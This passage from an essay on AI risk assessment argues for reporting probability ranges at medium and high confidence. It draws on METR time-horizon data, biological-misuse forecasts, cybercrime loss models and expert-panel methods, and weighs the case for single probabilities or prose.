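The spread between people's best guesses also leaves out how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that in a large panel of forecasts about AI, disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the total variation. The other half was uncertainty within individual forecasts.

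### Few past cases

Insurers have about 300 Atlantic storms to learn from. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, there have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and a trend from current systems would be of little use in predicting deaths from future ones.

A clean record, such as the few weeks of use that reassured METR, is weak evidence against rare harms. If each release had a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no serious harm would fall below 5 percent only after 59 releases. If each had a 1 percent chance, it would take 299 releases. No developer has released 299 comparable frontier models, so a claim that the probability is below 1 percent needs other evidence.

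Experiments can supply part of what an AI risk finding needs. Parry and colleagues ran their survey alongside a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were completed by 5.2 percent of those with large language models and the internet, and by 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent with the models and 12 percent without them.

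Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median for the 2028 outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the middle half of their answers covered a notably narrower range. They had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may come from people moving towards the group. Thirty of the 65 didn't change their estimate, which may have been reasonable because the trial tested only one step on the way to an outbreak, using models from mid-2025.

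For harms that researchers can break into steps and test in this way, the lack of past cases mostly widens the likelihood range. But there may be no evidence to justify an upper limit below 100 percent for a catastrophe that depends on systems nobody has built. An assessment body could still issue a likelihood and confidence statement about such a catastrophe, but it would be of little use.

### Evidence that ages within months

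METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they roughly triple in six months and grow tenfold in a year. If a report's evidence is six months old on publication, the models it describes would have about a third of the time horizon of the newest models.

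Forecasts can become outdated just as quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra had raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but they used a new and harder set of tasks, so we can't tell from their estimate which of her forecasts was better.

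A finding can stay useful longer if its conditions refer to AI capabilities as well as dates. In the biological survey, the median expert's estimate for 2028 was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. A reader who learned this could have replaced the 0.3 percent estimate with 1.5 percent without waiting for a new survey.

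However, the 1.5 percent was a poor guide too. When Parry and colleagues ran their survey later in 2025, a partly different mix of experts and forecasters still put the probability of a very similar outbreak at 0.3 percent, although the capability had arrived. People are apparently poor at predicting how a new capability will change their own estimates. An assessment body should therefore review a finding once its condition is met, and use the conditional number only until then.

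AI risk findings can use the format even though their evidence ages, but each one needs a date for its evidence and a condition that triggers a review. For the invented agent, the trigger could be a new version or the removal of human approval for payments. If a decision is hard to reverse, the likelihood range also has to allow for changes that might happen before it can be reversed.

### Evidence that developers keep private

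METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful test because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

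A reviewer can report a range without revealing all the evidence behind it. But outsiders can't examine the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations. A government without access might reasonably accept METR's interval at medium confidence and use a wider one at high confidence. A number that came only from the developer would be less useful, since nobody outside the company would have checked its basis.

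### Which risks suit the format now

Measured capabilities are the easiest case. METR already publishes intervals for time horizons and could calculate them at two statistical levels, as Hill's engineer does for the reactor part, but they would still be wide. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the model could do nearly all the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used measured human working times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimates for the rest.

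Statistical intervals also don't cover the difference between a test and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A high-confidence range for what AI can do in an office would have to include that gap.

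A finding would need to address a harm rather than just a capability, and cybercrime is probably the best candidate because its losses are already recorded. Losses reported to the FBI grew from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicts $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Anyone will be able to check the total, but it includes crimes that don't involve AI, so a finding about AI's contribution needs an additional method.

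Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, offer one. They model nine types of attack and estimate the yearly damage from four factors:

$$\text{damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

They estimate each factor without AI, then with AI at different scores on two cybersecurity tests. They then calculate the total many times, drawing values from the estimated distributions. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. But the experts' estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now.

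| Subject | Possible basis | Current figures | Use in Hill's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capabilities | Repeated tests | 5.3–66 hours for one model | Feasible now, but only as an input to a finding about harm |
| Cybercrime | Yearly losses, models of attacks | $46 billion or $70 billion in 2031, depending on AI progress | Feasible for total losses, harder for AI's share |
| Biological misuse | Laboratory trials, surveys | 0.005–1% for 2028 (middle half of forecasts) | Enough for some decisions, if experts can defend an upper limit |
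| Existential catastrophe | Argument and expert judgement | 0.12% or 20% by 2100 | Too wide for most choices |

Even the last row could justify a cheap precaution. If a safeguard costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000, it is worth buying whether the probability of that loss is 0.12 percent or 20 percent. But the range doesn't help when holding AI back and pressing ahead could each lead to catastrophe.

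### How experts could supply two ranges

Most surveys ask for a best guess, which corresponds to the smallest nested set. For the larger sets, experts would have to give and justify the upper limits they could defend with medium and with high confidence. They would also need a common standard for "medium" and "high", such as Hill's urn scale.

The Delphi method suits this well. Experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and answer again. Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts answer in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They calculated a separate distribution of the damage for each expert, then mixed these into one. For Hill's rule, an assessment body could keep the separate distributions as a set. It would still have to decide which distributions belong in the medium-confidence set, and picking the most popular would treat agreement among experts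 as evidence.

A panel's average can also come with an interval that looks like the one Hill's rule requires. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent around their panel's average of 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities. The interval describes how precisely they know that average. With a large enough panel, it would hardly widen even if half the experts said 1 percent and the other half 42, so nobody should use it as a high-confidence range for the risk itself.

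Murray and colleagues also tried using language models to imitate experts, which would make it much cheaper to produce findings for many risks. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but they were less uncertain, especially about more capable AI, and often predicted a smaller effect from AI. They might help with a first draft, but using them for the high-confidence range would be risky, because that range has to include what a typical expert overlooks.

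Human experts overlook things too. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that level by then. An assessment body could include some questions that will be answered soon, and widen a panel's ranges if too many of the answers fall outside them.

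### Who would set the cautiousness

In the example, the developer decided that losses above 100 require high confidence. But customers would bear much of the loss from a stolen account. If the developer expected to pay only a tenth of the 50,000, its own worst expected result at high confidence would be:

$$0.95 \times 1{,}000 - 0.05 \times 5{,}000 = 700$$

It would then go ahead with the large release, even though it used the right probabilities and required high confidence. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues see the same problem across AI risks. They consider users and the public most vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers, governments and regulators most responsible for acting.

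A legislature or a regulator is therefore better placed than a developer to set the cautiousness coefficient, at least when outsiders could suffer most of the harm. It could require, for instance, high confidence that the probability of a release causing more than $1 billion in losses is below 1 percent. Developers could gather the evidence, and independent reviewers could judge whether it meets the standard.

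Current thresholds usually don't specify how good the evidence for a probability must be. For example, Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 percent probability of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A developer could satisfy a rule based on that threshold with a best guess of 9 percent, even if nobody could rule out 30 percent.

### The case for a single probability or for prose

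A single probability is easier to score than a range. If a forecaster gives 100 independent harms a 1 percent probability each and five occur, the forecasts look too low. If an assessment body gives each harm a range of 0 to 5 percent, the same result is consistent with its ranges. An organisation worried about its reputation could therefore make its ranges so wide that it is never wrong. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Molly Hickman, 2024) defends probabilities partly because they let people track who makes accurate predictions, and presents them as a complement to scenarios and written analysis.

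An assessment body could keep this advantage by publishing a best estimate along with the two ranges. Readers who prefer to maximise expected value could use the estimate, and anyone could score it later. For rare catastrophes, scoring won't help much in either case, because there will be too few events to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

Hickman was replying to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object to such numbers altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they warn that "speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They are concerned with forecasts of rare, unique or distant events that depend on more than physics. Ranges only partly answer their objection. Experts who give a range of 0 to 5 percent still have to explain why it ends at 5 and not at 15, even though the range looks more modest than an estimate of 2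 percent. If their only reason is that they felt comfortable with 5, the range, like the estimate, is speculation expressed in numbers.

Their objection is strongest for existential catastrophe and much weaker for fraud or account theft, where there are past cases and new ones every year. Where nobody can defend an upper limit, an assessment body would do better to describe how the harm could come about, which safeguards would interrupt it and what evidence would show that it had become more probable. Officials couldn't put that description into Hill's formula, but they could still use it to choose precautions and commission tests.
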